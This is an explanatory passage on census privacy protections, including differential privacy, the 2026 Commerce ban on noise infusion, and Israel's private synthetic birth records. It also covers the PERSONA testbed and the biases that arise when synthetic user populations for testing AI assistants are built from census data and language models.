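Researchers first measured these errors in demonstration files, which the bureau made by running versions of the new system on 2010 data. Kenny, Kuriwaki and colleagues found in *The use of differential privacy for census data and its impact on redistricting* (2021) that the method systematically undercounted people in precincts that were mixed by race or party. The errors were large enough to make it difficult to draw districts with equal populations by the courts' standard. Researchers could also still use the protected data to predict a person's race accurately from their name and address.

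Differential privacy does not cover inferences from patterns in names and neighborhoods, so that last finding does not show that it failed. Mueller and Santos-Lozada (2022), who also studied demonstration data, found that discrepancies disproportionately affected rural and non-white populations.

The bureau replied that the demonstration data were not final. In June 2021 it raised the total budget for the redistricting data from 12.2 to 19.61, including the part for housing units, and adjusted the system to improve the figures for small areas. It aimed for the share of the largest racial or ethnic group to be accurate to within five percentage points at least 95% of the time in areas with 500 or more people. Because this target applies to the largest group's share, it guarantees little about a group of seven people in a small town.

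The bureau also released the noisy counts from before the correction, which don't have the bias caused by removing negative counts. In *Evaluating bias and noise induced by the U.S. Census Bureau's privacy protection methods* (2024), Kenny, McCartan and colleagues found these counts too noisy to use directly, especially for Hispanic and multiracial people. TopDown's corrections greatly reduced the noise, making the counts about as accurate as those produced by swapping, the older method. The errors from both methods were generally no larger than other census errors, but they could be substantial in places with few residents.

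This later comparison weakens the claim that differential privacy made the census unusually inaccurate. Swapping had also introduced errors, but the bureau kept the details of the method secret, so users could not account for them. A developer building synthetic users can safely ignore the noise when working from national shares by age and race, but not when creating a realistic population for a single village.

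### The order of June 4, 2026

The Department of Commerce's *Disclosure Avoidance for Statistical Products* (Department Administrative Order 216-26, 2026) covers the Census Bureau and the Bureau of Economic Analysis. It defines noise infusion as modifying a dataset by adding random values to some of its entries, and bans it for all statistical products. The agencies must instead prefer coarsening, which means publishing less detail through rounding, grouping or ranges. They may use suppression, which means withholding values, only as a last resort.

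The order doesn't mention swapping or synthetic data, but the Census Bureau's *Understanding the New Disclosure Avoidance Policy* classifies both as noise infusion. *Accuracy, Access, and Confidentiality* (Hart, 2026) reports that the bureau's deputy director justified this by pointing out that researchers and the bureau itself had long defined swapping this way. The ban therefore covers swapping, which protected the 2010 tables, as well as the system used in 2020.

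The bureau's staff may still use synthetic values to fill in missing answers, model small areas, run simulations and let researchers develop code for a validation server, but they may not use synthesis as the final protection for a published product. Brookings' *What's the noise?* reports that the SIPP Synthetic Beta and its validation service are exempt. This fits the rule, since validation makes the synthetic file a tool for preparing an analysis rather than the source of the published result. The rule would not allow the bureau to publish a synthetic file as a substitute for real microdata.

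There are several other exceptions:

- Products that the bureau has already published, such as the 2020 census, remain available. Staff can also keep using internal files that already contain noise, provided they add no more.
- Researchers can use other methods in papers and presentations that carry a disclaimer that the views are their own.
- Data on employers and workers will keep their noise for now, because agreements with about a dozen states require it.
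- The bureau may release a random subsample of records or use probabilistic rounding, although the latter needs approval for each product and is not available for the 2030 census.

The bureau classifies probabilistic rounding as coarsening because the underlying records do not change, even though the published number is random. To round a count of 7 to a multiple of 5, for example, a computer might publish 5 with 60% probability and 10 with 40% probability. The average is 7, so the method is unbiased.

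### Reasons for the ban and objections to it

The order states that the department's primary objective is to provide "accurate and objective information", but does not explain why noise conflicts with this more than other methods do. At a statistics conference in August 2026, Bureau officials said that noise changes published figures in ways that are hard to explain, which can undermine public trust. Jarosz, Lee and Dick (2026), in *How Will Methodology Restrictions Affect Demographic and Economic Data?*, report that the officials supported this claim with anecdotes but no robust research.

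One argument for the ban is that readers can see where a table has lost detail, because a cell is blank or an age range is wide, but they can't tell a noisy 7 from an exact 7. Officials also argued that the balance between accuracy, detail and confidentiality is a policy decision. Hart, who leads the nonprofit Data Foundation, agreed that the choice of ε had always been a policy decision, though bureau staff had presented it as a technical one.

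Critics reply that a department can make accuracy its top priority without prohibiting a method, and let statisticians decide how to achieve it. Several members of the conference audience made this point, and others objected that the order had bypassed the usual public and expert review. The Population Association of America (PAA, 2026) joined four other organizations in warning that the order would lead to less privacy, less usable data, or both. Jarosz and colleagues also cite leaked documents that use the order as a reason to remove questions on race, ethnicity and sexual orientation from the 2030 census. They consider these documents evidence that the department had other motives.

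The main technical difficulty is preventing the reconstruction of individual records. The law still forbids the bureau to publish information that would let someone identify respondents, including through reconstruction, and officials acknowledged that AI tools make this risk harder to assess. Without swapping or noise, a successful reconstruction would reveal people's actual answers. The bureau can prevent this only by publishing fewer or less detailed tables. The last redistricting file without noise, from 1980, had less detail on race, no counts of the voting-age population, and block-level data only in some areas.

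"Accuracy" therefore has different meanings in this dispute. Coarsening makes each published number more likely to be correct but leaves more questions unanswered. Users who need a detail that the bureau no longer publishes have to guess, and an approximate figure would often have been more accurate.

### How coarsening and suppression remove small groups

*Federal Policy Will Limit the Public Data Available to NC Communities* (Quinterno, 2026) gives the example of a block with one Asian American household. An exact table would expose the household. Under swapping, staff could exchange it with a household in the next block that differed only in race, and the town's totals would remain correct. Under the new order, the bureau has to combine the block with others or withhold its figures.

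Withholding one number is rarely enough. Suppose a town has 200 older residents and the bureau suppresses any count below five:

| Older residents | Need an interpreter | Do not | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Isolated | 9 | 51 | 60 |
| Not isolated | 3 | 137 | 140 |
| Total | 12 | 188 | 200 |

If the bureau blanks out only the 3, anyone can recover it by subtracting 9 from 12. The bureau must therefore also hide another count in the same row and another in the same column. Both can still be worked out from the fourth count and the totals, so the bureau must hide the fourth count too. Only the totals remain, even though three of the four counts were large enough to publish.

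Someone who builds a synthetic population from these totals may assume that isolation and the need for an interpreter are unrelated. They would then expect 60 × 12/200 = 3.6 isolated residents who need an interpreter, when the real number is nine. A table with Laplace noise at ε = 0.5 would show a count centered on nine, with a standard deviation of 2.8. The same ε covers all four cells because each resident is in only one. The noisy figure is much more useful here than the blank, although each number in the noisy table is slightly wrong.

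Rounding keeps more of the pattern, but the rounded figures may not add up. Rounding to the nearest five turns 9 into 10 and 3 into 5, which add up to 15, while their total of 12 becomes 10. Quinterno notes that rounding also offers little protection for small counts, so grouping is more effective. The bureau could combine the town with its neighbors, but the figures would then describe a larger area, where the relationship between isolation and language might differ. It could also replace "needs an interpreter" with a broader category, but that would remove the group from the table.

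Small places are more likely to face these choices. In North Carolina, 21% of counties have fewer than 20,000 residents, and 59% of incorporated municipalities have 2,500 or fewer. The bureau has confirmed that the order can reduce the detail available for small areas and groups, and is looking for ways to meet their needs.

### The delay to the American Community Survey

The first major test of the order was the American Community Survey (ACS), an annual survey on more than 40 topics, including language, income and health insurance. The bureau publishes one-year estimates for areas with at least 65,000 residents, plus some simpler tables for areas with at least 20,000. Estimates for smaller areas combine five years of responses.

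On August 4, 2026, the bureau announced that it could not give a date for the 2025 one-year estimates, which are normally released in September. The Census Project (2026), a coalition of data users, blamed the order and urged the department to resolve the problem. The bureau released the estimates on October 29. CTData's *The Census Bureau Has Implemented a New Disclosure Avoidance Policy* (2026) compared a sample of tables containing small cells with those from the previous four years. It found no conclusive evidence of systematic changes or a reduction in the available data.

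This is better than many critics feared, but it was a relatively easy test because the one-year estimates leave out the small places where suppression and grouping are most likely to be needed. The five-year estimates will be more informative. They normally appear in December, but on December 4 the Census Bureau (2026) said it was working toward a release in January 2027.

The new five-year file will combine responses from 2021 to 2024, which the bureau protected using the old methods, and responses from 2025, which fall under the new ones. The share of data under the new rules will grow each year until 2029, when the first fully compliant file should appear.

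### Consequences for synthetic users built from the survey

Developers who need combinations of attributes can use the survey's public microdata, which contain individual records for about 1% of the population. Each record keeps a respondent's age, language, income and household together, so a developer doesn't have to assume that these are unrelated. But the sample includes few people from rare groups, even before the bureau applies privacy protections. A group of 700 people nationwide will have about seven records. Random selection of households alone gives this count a standard deviation of about √7, or 2.6, close to the 2.8 from the noise in the earlier illustration.

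Older files also contain some invented values. Hart gives partial synthesis of sensitive attributes in the ACS as an example of a method the bureau can no longer use. A synthetic user based on an older record may therefore have an attribute that the respondent did not have. This should become less common under the new rules, but more attributes may be missing or vague.

A developer then has to decide how to fill the gaps. If a future file replaced exact ages above 75 with a single category, for example, a language model could still write a convincing profile of an 83-year-old. But the survey would no longer show how many people of that age live alone or speak little English, so those details would come from the model instead of the data. Treating a suppressed cell as zero would be worse, because it would exclude the group from the test.

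The gradual transition also complicates comparisons over time. Suppose a developer rebuilds the test population each year and finds that an assistant has become safer for older people who live alone. The assistant may have improved, or the new file may contain fewer of the people for whom the assistant works badly. To find out which, the developer can keep the old population and run the new version of the assistant on both populations. The old files remain available because the order applies only to new releases.

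## Israel's birth registry: synthetic records under differential privacy

The US order of June 2026 stopped the Census Bureau from publishing synthetic records as a substitute for real ones. Israel's Ministry of Health had published synthetic birth records in February 2024, using differential privacy to protect the mothers and newborns in its registry. In *Differentially Private Release of Israel's National Registry of Live Births*, Hod and Canetti (2024) explain how they designed the release with the ministry. They know of no earlier release like it in medicine. A developer could draw synthetic users from such a file to test a pregnancy assistant, for example.

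### Why the ministry wanted records

The ministry's health research platform, TIMNA, managed the project. The registry's steward, other ministry officials, a biostatistician and a pediatrician also took part. The ministry had already picked six of the registry's dozens of fields: month of birth, mother's age, her number of live births so far, week of pregnancy, the baby's sex and birth weight.

The release covers 2014, the earliest year available, so that the ministry could learn from feedback before publishing more valuable recent data. It leaves out twins and other multiple births, about 4.6% of the total, so that each record represents one birth. The team also removed less than 1.5% of the records because they were incomplete, implausible or extreme, which left 165,915. One rule excluded every mother under 20 with more than three births. Some of these records were probably errors, but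 the rule would also have removed any accurate ones before the team added noise.

Hod and Canetti first proposed publishing noisy tables, for which the theory is most developed. TIMNA's staff insisted on microdata. They then also objected to synthetic records, because medical researchers might regard them as fake and suspect the government of hiding something. Their real concern, which emerged in discussion, was the lack of any link between released rows and real ones.

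To address this concern, the team required at least 95% of the released records to pair one to one with similar real records, a requirement it called faithfulness. Two records counted as similar if they agreed on month, number of births and sex, and differed by at most one step in one of the other three fields.

Later, registry officials asked that no released record be unique. Differential privacy does not require this, but the officials thought the public would expect it. So the software deletes or duplicates rare rows. If the minimum is two copies, for example, a combination of values that occurs once is equally likely to be deleted or duplicated, which leaves its expected count unchanged.

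### From noisy tables to records

Most successful methods for private synthetic tables follow the same steps:

1. **Choose some low-order tables**, meaning tables that combine only a few attributes, such as age by number of births.
2. **Add random noise** to the counts in those tables.
3. **Fit a model** of the full joint distribution that agrees with the noisy tables as closely as possible.
4. **Sample records** from the model.

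Only the first two steps use the real data, so only they consume the privacy-loss budget. The software can draw any number of records from the finished model without further privacy loss.

The first step needs protection because the choice of tables can reveal something about the data. Methods usually choose the tables with the exponential mechanism, a random draw in which tables with higher scores are more likely to be picked. The methods differ mainly in how they score the tables.

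PrivBayes, the method behind the Israeli file, models attributes in sequence, much as the Census Bureau did for survey records, but each attribute depends on only a few earlier ones, called its parents. The method privately selects the parents, adds Laplace noise to the table of counts for each attribute and its parents, and converts the noisy counts into probabilities.

MST, introduced in *Winning the NIST Contest* (2021), looks for a maximum spanning tree of attribute pairs. This is the set of pairs that connects all the attributes without forming a loop and has the highest total correlation. With 24 attributes, the tree contains 23 of the 276 possible pairs.

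AIM chooses its tables one at a time. *Bounding the Excess Risk for Linear Models* (2024) describes how, in each round, the algorithm compares its current model with the real data, privately selects a table that the model reproduces badly, measures that table with Gaussian noise and refits the model. The selection also depends on how relevant each table is to a list of intended analyses. A developer who cares about older people who need an interpreter could add the combination of age and interpreter need to that list.

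*PRISMA* (2026), which generates private synthetic data from cars, uses AIM because it performed best in a recent benchmark. It also notes that AIM skips tables that would make the model too large for the available memory.

### Relationships outside the chosen tables

A relationship that none of the chosen tables covers may be wrong in the synthetic file even if the tables contain no noise. Suppose a population of 10,000 includes 30 people who are old, isolated and in need of an interpreter. Someone could remove these 30 people, remove 30 from each group with exactly one of the three attributes, and add 30 to each group with exactly two and to the group with none. This would eliminate the group with all three attributes without changing any two-way table.

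Two-way tables therefore do not determine this group's size. The software estimates it by making an assumption, usually that the variables have no relationships beyond those in the tables. If that assumption is wrong, reducing the noise will not correct it.

In 2011 Jonathan Ullman and Salil Vadhan proved, under a standard assumption from cryptography, that no efficient algorithm can take every possible dataset and produce differentially private records that keep all the two-way tables, which show how pairs of attributes are related, approximately correct. An algorithm is efficient if its running time stays manageable as the number of attributes grows. Hod and Canetti cite the theorem as a reason to document which analyses a file supports.

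The theorem describes the worst case, so good results remain possible on ordinary data with few attributes. The Israeli file has 12 × 10 × 5 × 6 × 2 × 32 = 230,400 possible combinations of values, which a computer can easily list. A hundred yes-or-no attributes would have about 10³⁰. An agency can also still publish noisy two-way tables under the theorem, but it is hard to find a single set of records that agrees with all of them.

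### Acceptance criteria

General theory could not guarantee that the Israeli file would be accurate enough, so the team and the future users set eight acceptance criteria in advance, each with a measure of error and a limit. The ministry would publish a file only if it met all eight.

| Measure | Limit | Published result |
|---|---|---|
| Largest error in any count in any table, as a share of all births | 1% | 0.44% |
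| Largest ratio between real and synthetic counts for a single value | 1.4 | 1.28 |
| Largest error in a group's mean number of births | 0.3 | −0.01 |
| Largest error in a group's mean birth weight | 100 g | 28.6 g |
| Largest error in a group's mean week of pregnancy | 1 week | 0.06 weeks |
| Total difference between regression coefficients | 30 | 27.2 |
| Difference in a regression's average prediction error | 5 g | 0.35 g |
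| Records without a similar real record | 5% | 3.9% |

The regressions predict birth weight from the other fields. Testing a file against the real records also uses private data, so the team added noise to the results. The noise made one of the errors slightly negative, which would otherwise be impossible. It also meant that a bad file could pass by luck. The users had asked for a limit of 2 on the ratio in the second row, but the team lowered it to 1.4 so that a file with a true ratio of 2 or more would have only a 5% chance of passing.

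These results are good for the national analyses the users had in mind, but guarantee much less about rare combinations of attributes. An error of 0.44% is about 730 births. A file could omit all 700 mothers with a particular combination of age, week of pregnancy and birth weight without exceeding that figure. The second criterion protects small groups better because it is relative, but it covers only one attribute at a time. Most errors are probably well below the maximum, although users cannot tell which ones.

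A developer who adopted such criteria for synthetic users would therefore need to name the important small groups beforehand and set a limit on relative error for each. But measuring relative error in a small group uses more of the privacy budget. The ratio criterion used 0.30 of the budget in each attempt, while the criterion for all the tables used 0.01.

### Choosing a model privately

The team did not know which generator would meet the criteria. It considered PrivBayes and several alternatives, including neural networks, with many settings and several ways to group the values. MST and AIM were not yet available in the software package it used.

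Trying one of these options on the real data used ε = 4 to fit a model and 0.99 to test the resulting file, so publishing the results of ten attempts would normally have meant a total privacy loss of ε = 49.9. The team instead used private selection, a procedure by Jingcheng Liu and Kunal Talwar. It picks a configuration at random, generates a file and tests it, then repeats this until a file passes. Nobody outside the secure system learns anything about the failed attempts.

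The total cost is only twice that of one attempt, however many attempts fail. The reason is that the probability of releasing a particular file x is

Pr[release x] = Pr[an attempt produces x and x passes] / Pr[an attempt passes]

Replacing one person's record can change the numerator and the denominator by a factor of at most exp(4.99) each. The ratio can therefore change by a factor of at most exp(2 × 4.99) = exp(9.98), so the release's total budget is ε = 9.98.

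The procedure might never have stopped if no configuration could pass. To avoid this, the team first tested configurations on a sample of public United States birth records about the size of the Israeli registry. It kept only those that passed at least 10% of the time, all of which used PrivBayes. This worked because similar public data existed, but there is often no such data for records of rare users.

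Hod and Canetti later found that they could have used 0.43 less of the privacy budget by fitting one regression before the loop instead of inside it. They could not run the improved version because a second release would have used more of the budget than the ministry would allow.

The chosen ε of 9.98 is high, and because exp(9.98) is about 22,000, the formal guarantee is weak against an attacker with unlimited knowledge. The team found that ε = 1 gave inadequate accuracy, and aimed to stay below 10 because many earlier releases had used comparable values. It also relied on experiments in which real attacks achieved much less than the formal limit allows.

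### How privacy changes the size of small groups

In *Robin Hood and Matthew Effects*, Ganev, Oprisanu and De Cristofaro (2021) studied who loses accuracy when a generator adds noise. They compared PrivBayes with two differentially private neural networks, PATE-GAN and DP-WGAN. Their data included 32,561 records from the 1994 US census and 49,983 from Texas hospitals. For each setting, they trained ten generators and drew ten synthetic files from each.

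Stronger privacy made PrivBayes overrepresent small groups and PATE-GAN underrepresent them. PrivBayes sets negative noisy counts to zero, which adds people to nearly empty cells, as in the census tables. PATE-GAN learned mostly from the majority. When the researchers reduced one sex to less than 10% of the census data, or less than 25% of the hospital data, PATE-GAN generated almost no records of that sex at nearly every privacy level. DP-WGAN often kept group proportions roughly right when ε was above 0.1, but did worse when the data had many classes.

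Correct group proportions would not have been enough to preserve accuracy for the smaller group. The researchers also trained models on the synthetic files to predict income or length of hospital stay, then tested them on real records. Accuracy generally fell further for the smaller group, even when PrivBayes had made that group larger, because the added records contained more noise and less information about how the group's attributes were related.

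At ε of 0.1 or less, PATE-GAN also produced synthetic files in which sex was linked to income or length of stay, although the researchers had balanced the data so that sex was unrelated to either. A tester who used these records might blame an assistant for treating men and women differently when the difference came from the synthetic population.

### Outliers: exposed or poorly represented

Avoiding this loss of accuracy may reduce privacy for unusual individuals. Stadler, Oprisanu and Troncoso (2020), in *Synthetic Data*, tested whether an attacker who saw a synthetic file could tell if a particular person had been in the original data. They chose five random people and five outliers, such as patients with extremely high hospital charges, from each of two datasets, and generated synthetic files of 1,000 records. They scored protection from 0, where the synthetic file is as revealing as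 the original, to 1, where the attacker learns nothing about the person's presence.

Without differential privacy, the random people scored close to 1. In the hospital data, four of the five outliers averaged below 0.8 across three generators under one of the attacks. One outlier scored almost 0 when the generator was CTGAN, a neural network.

Differential privacy should have protected these people, but at first two of the five outliers scored below 0.1 at ε = 0.1, where the theoretical minimum was 0.89. The available software for PrivBayes and PATE-GAN read each attribute's range directly from the private data, so the patient with the largest bill changed the range, and the change was visible in the output. After the researchers supplied the ranges separately, most outliers received the guaranteed protection. Hod and Canetti made the same correction to PrivBayes before using it in Israel.

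This protection also removed useful information. In one case, including an unusual patient in the original data made a prediction for a similar patient 19 percentage points more likely to be correct. Conventional anonymization preserved this benefit but left the first patient's protection score below 0.3. PrivBayes with ε = 1 raised the score to at least 0.77 but cut the benefit to two percentage points. The comparison covered few individuals, so its exact numbers may not apply elsewhere, but the conflict between privacy and usefulness arises because differential privacy limits any one record's influence.

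Larger samples help with patterns that many people share, but not with a pattern that still appears in only one person. With 1,000 records, models trained on PrivBayes data at ε = 10 predicted patients' risk of death with 62.0% accuracy, compared with 72.2% for models trained on real data. With 5,000 records, the figures were 68.4% and 74.2%.

### Large groups can be lost too

Privacy protections can degrade the data on a group even when the group is not small. Sen, Task and colleagues (2023), in *Diverse Community Data for Benchmarking Data Privacy Algorithms*, describe a problem they call subpopulation dispersal. For example, two groups might each have 400 people. In the first, attributes are strongly related, so its members fall into four cells of 100. In the second, attributes are more independent, and its members are spread over 100 cells of four. A rule that suppresses cells with fewer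 than five people would leave the first group intact and erase the second.

Researchers at NIST built a benchmark with 24 attributes from the American Community Survey in three files: 7,634 people from fairly homogeneous communities near Boston, 9,276 from diverse communities around Dallas and Fort Worth, and 27,254 from 20 areas across the country. The national file has fewer than 1,400 people per area on average, so combinations of attributes within one area quickly become rare.

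NIST's Collaborative Research Cycle invited companies, universities and agencies to protect these files with any method. By 2023 it had collected 453 versions, of which 258 used differential privacy. Sen and colleagues compared results for the four largest combinations of race and sex. The versions were generally less accurate for groups with more dispersed attributes, although some methods did equally well for all four groups. None of the versions they compared combined high accuracy, equal treatment of the groups and negligible privacy leakage.

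They also examined several methods in detail. The table shows how many unique records reappeared unchanged in the protected file. It gives accuracy as the size of a random sample of the original data that would have a similar error.

| Method | Unique records that reappear | Equivalent random sample |
|---|---|---|
| Noisy count of every combination, ε = 10 | 100% | about 90% |
| MST, ε = 10 | 13.6% | 10% |
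| PACSynth, ε = 10, which also removes rare combinations | 0.87% | about 1% |
| Decision trees, no differential privacy | 2.54% | about 40% |
| MOSTLY AI's neural network, no differential privacy | 0.03% | about 30% |

Contributors could use different subsets of the attributes, so the rows are only roughly comparable, but the first three show very different results at the same ε. The small amount of noise explains the first result. At ε = 10, Laplace noise has a scale of 0.1, and the chance that it exceeds half a person is exp(−5), or 0.7%, so rounding to whole numbers would recover almost every count. The low figures in the last two rows do not prove that those methods are safe, because the test detects only exact copies.

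Even accurate methods distorted some relationships within groups. MST and the decision trees strengthened the link between education and income among Black women, whose attributes were more dispersed than those of other groups. The stronger link could make a real disparity look smaller. The synthetic records would include too many highly educated Black women with high incomes, so a test of a financial assistant could miss bad advice to highly educated Black women with low incomes.

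### What ε reveals about protection

In *SoK*, Golob, Pentyala and De Cock (2026) compared 14 attacks on 13 methods across five datasets. Their attacks had won first place in NIST's 2025 competition. In each test, the attacker knew some attributes of a person, such as age and sex, and used the synthetic file to infer the rest.

The choice of generator affected the risk far more than the choice of attack. For the six differentially private generators, including PrivBayes, MST and AIM, lowering ε reduced the attacker's success only once ε fell below about 10. Raising ε from 10 to 1,000 increased success by about one percentage point for most of them, and by at most 3.5. In that range, the structure of the model limited what an attacker could learn from the file, and the noise had little effect.

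The Israeli release is close to this threshold, so a smaller ε would probably have given more practical protection. A much larger ε might have exposed little more, but it would not have restored relationships that the model could not represent.

Differential privacy also spread the risk evenly across people, while a diffusion model, which generates records by gradually removing noise from random values, concentrated it on people with rare demographic characteristics. Most successful inferences in the study came from general patterns in the population, which differential privacy is not guaranteed to hide.

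### Including the noise in the margin of error

A user who treats private synthetic records as an ordinary survey will overstate their precision. Suppose 60 of 200 older people in a survey are isolated, and the agency adds noise to the 60 with ε = 0.1. The share is 30%, with a standard error of 3.2 percentage points from sampling. The noise has a standard deviation of 14 people, or 7.1 points. The two sources of error are independent, so the combined standard error is

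√(3.2² + 7.1²) = 7.8 points

The 95% interval should run from about 15% to 45%. If the synthetic share were 30%, an analyst who ignored the noise would report 24% to 36%.

Drawing more synthetic files from the same fitted model would not reveal the problem, because every file would share the same error. Noise-aware inference avoids this by treating the true table as unknown. The software draws many tables that could plausibly have produced the published noisy one, then generates a file from each. The files now differ partly because of the privacy noise, so combining rules like those for the SIPP files can account for that noise in the margin of error. *Noise-Aware Statistical Inference with Differentially Private Synthetic Data* (2022) applies this approach to synthetic records. *Noise-Calibrated Inference from Differentially Private Sufficient Statistics in Exponential Families* (2026) covers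 the related problem of drawing conclusions directly from noisy summary statistics.

*AIM* (McKenna, Mullins and colleagues, 2022) gives limits on the error of each query, which hold with high probability and can serve as confidence intervals. The Israeli release instead came with its eight measured errors and details of the noise in them. Users can tell from these how far off certain results could be, but they do not get an interval for each new analysis.

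Wider intervals better reflect the uncertainty about small groups in a test of personalized AI, but they may also make the test inconclusive. If an assistant's safety score for isolated older people depends on the share who need an interpreter, a noisy estimate of that share adds uncertainty to the score. Running more conversations reduces the uncertainty from the conversations but not the uncertainty about the population. As with the SIPP files, the interval also does not account for a relationship that the generator left out.

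## PERSONA: census profiles completed by a language model

The statistical agencies started from records that each contained all of one person's attributes. Developers of personalized AI rarely have such records. They may want to test whether an assistant serves religious and secular users equally well, but the US census covers age and household, not personal values. Someone has to take those values from another source or invent them.

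*PERSONA* (Castricato, Lile and colleagues, 2025) introduces a testbed for studying pluralistic alignment, which means making AI systems work well for users whose values differ. Developers often train a model on the pooled preferences of many raters, which can reinforce majority opinions. The testbed contains 1,586 synthetic users, 3,868 questions and 317,200 pairs of answers, each marked with the answer that a particular synthetic user would prefer.

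### Building the profiles

The team built each profile in four steps:

1. **Sample census attributes.** These came from the public microdata of the American Community Survey and included age, income and household type.
2. **Check for contradictions.** GPT-4 looked for impossible combinations, such as a child who earns hundreds of thousands of dollars a year. About 8.5% of the profiles failed, and the team drew new ones.
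3. **Fill in missing fields by fixed procedures.** Software drew five personality traits using published probabilities, and took core values, quirks and mannerisms from a list the team had compiled.
4. **Have GPT-4 write the open-ended fields**, such as lifestyle.

One finished profile describes a 73-year-old retired manager who was born in the Philippines, votes Democratic, enjoys gardening, and is extremely open to new experiences but not very agreeable. Her age and birthplace are the kind of facts the survey records. Her politics and personality come from the later steps, and PERSONA does not describe any link between the personality traits drawn for a profile and the person's age or work.

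Castricato and colleagues compared the distributions of individual attributes with census data and found a close match. Combinations of attributes could still be too common or too rare. The contradiction check would not detect this, because an older person's profile is consistent whether or not that person is isolated.

Real records seldom contradict themselves, so the 8.5% failure rate suggests that the team combined some attributes from different people. *LLM Generated Persona is a Promise with a Catch* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes the method this way and criticizes it for not calibrating the profiles to a real joint distribution. An audit of Korean profiles, described in the next section, measured this kind of error directly.

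### Preferences that no real user expressed

The questions came from PRISM, a collection of real people's conversations with language models. PERSONA kept 3,868 of PRISM's 8,011 prompts, dropping those that were very short, those that were not questions and those that GPT-4 classified as not controversial.

To make a preference pair, GPT-4 first answered a question without a profile. It then received a user's profile, criticized its answer from that user's point of view and rewrote it. PERSONA assumes that the user prefers the rewritten answer. When GPT-4 played the user and chose between the two, it picked the rewritten one 96% of the time, but this mainly shows that GPT-4 is consistent with itself. Each synthetic user has 200 pairs, half for training and half for testing.

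The team matched users with questions at random, so that a model could not infer the user from the topic. This is sensible for training, but real people choose their own questions. One of the published profiles is a ten-year-old whose entry for political views is "Too young to have political views", and she is as likely as anyone to be paired with a question about politics. An average score over all pairs is therefore a poor measure of how well a system would serve the US public.

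### The human check and the benchmark scores

To check the role-playing, the team recruited 80 raters online and assigned four to each of 20 profiles. Each rater read one profile and, for each of ten questions, chose the answer they thought the person described would prefer. The team then compared the majority choice of three raters with the choices of four language models, keeping the fourth rater as a spare.

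It measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

GPT-4's values were mostly between 0.6 and 0.8. If chance agreement were 50%, GPT-4 and the raters would have made the same choice 80% to 90% of the time. Llama 3 70B and Mistral Large agreed with the raters even more often.

However, raters were instructed to answer as the invented person would, not give their own preferences. The check therefore shows that people and models have similar ideas about what a retired Filipino American gardener would like. They could share a stereotype and both be wrong. Measuring response error would require real people with these attributes to answer for themselves.

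PERSONA also includes a benchmark in which a model answers a question and a judge model that has the user's profile decides whether the answer needs further personalization. Models that did not receive the profile passed about 5% of the time, whatever their size. Every model did best when it summarized the relevant parts of the profile before answering. These summaries most often left out age and lifestyle. Leaving them out may be harmless for questions about controversial opinions, but a benchmark that rewards doing so would be a poor test of medical advice for older people. When models had up to 16 attempts per question, Llama 3 70B outperformed all the OpenAI models tested, including GPT-4o.

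### Statistical matching

Statistical agencies and market researchers have long needed to combine variables that no single survey records together. One survey might record income and another spending, with no respondents in common. Statistical matching, also called data fusion, links the two through attributes that both surveys record. For each person in the first survey, the software finds a similar person in the second and copies over the missing values.

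This relies on the conditional independence assumption. If Z stands for the shared attributes, X for those only in the first file and Y for those only in the second, the assumption is

p(x, y | z) = p(x | z) × p(y | z)

In other words, X and Y are unrelated among people who have the same Z. For example, older people may be more likely both to live alone and to prefer phone calls to apps. If age is the only reason these go together, matching people by age will produce the right combinations, but if living alone also makes people want to talk to someone, matching will make the relationship too weak.

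The two files cannot settle which is true. Rässler (2004), in *Data Fusion*, shows how much they leave open. If Z has a correlation of 0.9 with X and 0.8 with Y, the correlation between X and Y must lie within

0.9 × 0.8 ± √[(1 − 0.9²)(1 − 0.8²)] = 0.72 ± 0.26

Any correlation from 0.46 to 0.98 fits the data equally well, and assuming conditional independence gives the midpoint of that range. Demographic attributes usually predict values much less well than this. If both correlations were 0.3, the formula would give 0.09 ± 0.91, so the true correlation could be anywhere from −0.82 to 1.

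The same uncertainty affects counts. Suppose a census-style file shows that 300 of 1,000 older people are isolated, and a separate survey of values finds that 200 in 1,000 older people distrust doctors. Matching on age alone would give 300 × 200/1,000 = 60 people who are isolated and distrust doctors. The real number could be anything from 0 to 200, and these might be the people a health assistant fails.

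The usual checks would not reveal the error. Rässler describes how a German media research association tested matched files by checking that the copied attributes kept their original distribution and their relationship to the shared attributes. A file with 60 isolated people who distrust doctors could pass these tests whether the true number was 0 or 200. Eurostat, the EU's statistical office, has the same difficulty when it combines data on income, consumption and wealth. In *Overcoming the Conditional Independence Assumption in matching income, consumption and wealth*, Rioboo Leston and Oehler note that the assumption may not hold and is hard to test.

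Even a small source that records both attributes can resolve much of this uncertainty. If a survey asked 200 older people both questions and found 24 who were isolated and distrusted doctors, the estimate would be 12%, with a 95% interval of about 7.5% to 16.5%, or 75 to 165 people per 1,000. That interval excludes the 60 that matching produced. When no such source exists, Rässler recommends using multiple imputation to create several files under different assumptions about the unknown relationship. A tester could then see whether the assistant's result depends on the assumption.

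PERSONA does neither. It draws personality traits at random, apparently with no link to the census attributes, which assumes even more than conditional independence. GPT-4 supplies the relationships in the open-ended fields.

### How model-written details shift opinions

A language model that fills in the most plausible detail for each person can produce an implausible population. Its training on a great deal of text about how people's attributes go together may make it seem better than an independence assumption, but it doesn't prevent this problem. Rässler recounts Rubin's example of a coin that lands heads 60% of the time, with 9,000 of 10,000 results missing. Filling every gap with heads is right 60% of the time but raises the share of heads to 96%. Random draws at the correct rate are right only 52% of the time but keep the share at 60%.

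Li and colleagues tested how simulated opinions change as a model writes more of each profile. They used four types of profile:

- **Census only:** age, sex, race and state, drawn from their joint distribution.
- **Objective details:** a model adds facts such as income and occupation, choosing from census categories.
- **Subjective details:** it also adds attributes such as political views and leisure interests.
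- **Free description:** it writes a life story based on the census attributes.

In the second and third types, a model fills in a template, as in PERSONA. The researchers drew 1,000 people per state and used six open models to write about a million profiles. A model then played each person and chose between Donald Trump and Kamala Harris in the 2024 presidential election.

When Llama 3.1 70B wrote the profiles and simulated the votes, the census-only profiles came closest to the real result. Each further type of profile moved the vote to the left, until the Democrats won every state, whereas Trump actually won 31 of the 50. Simulations of the 2016 and 2020 elections also shifted to the left, although those results were probably in the models' training data. The researchers also had each model answer using profiles written by the others, and concluded that the bias was not specific to one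 model.

Because the voting model stayed the same while the profiles changed, the drift must come from the added text. Predictions from the census-only profiles may still be wrong for individuals, even if the state totals look reasonable, because those profiles leave out most of what matters for predicting a person's vote.

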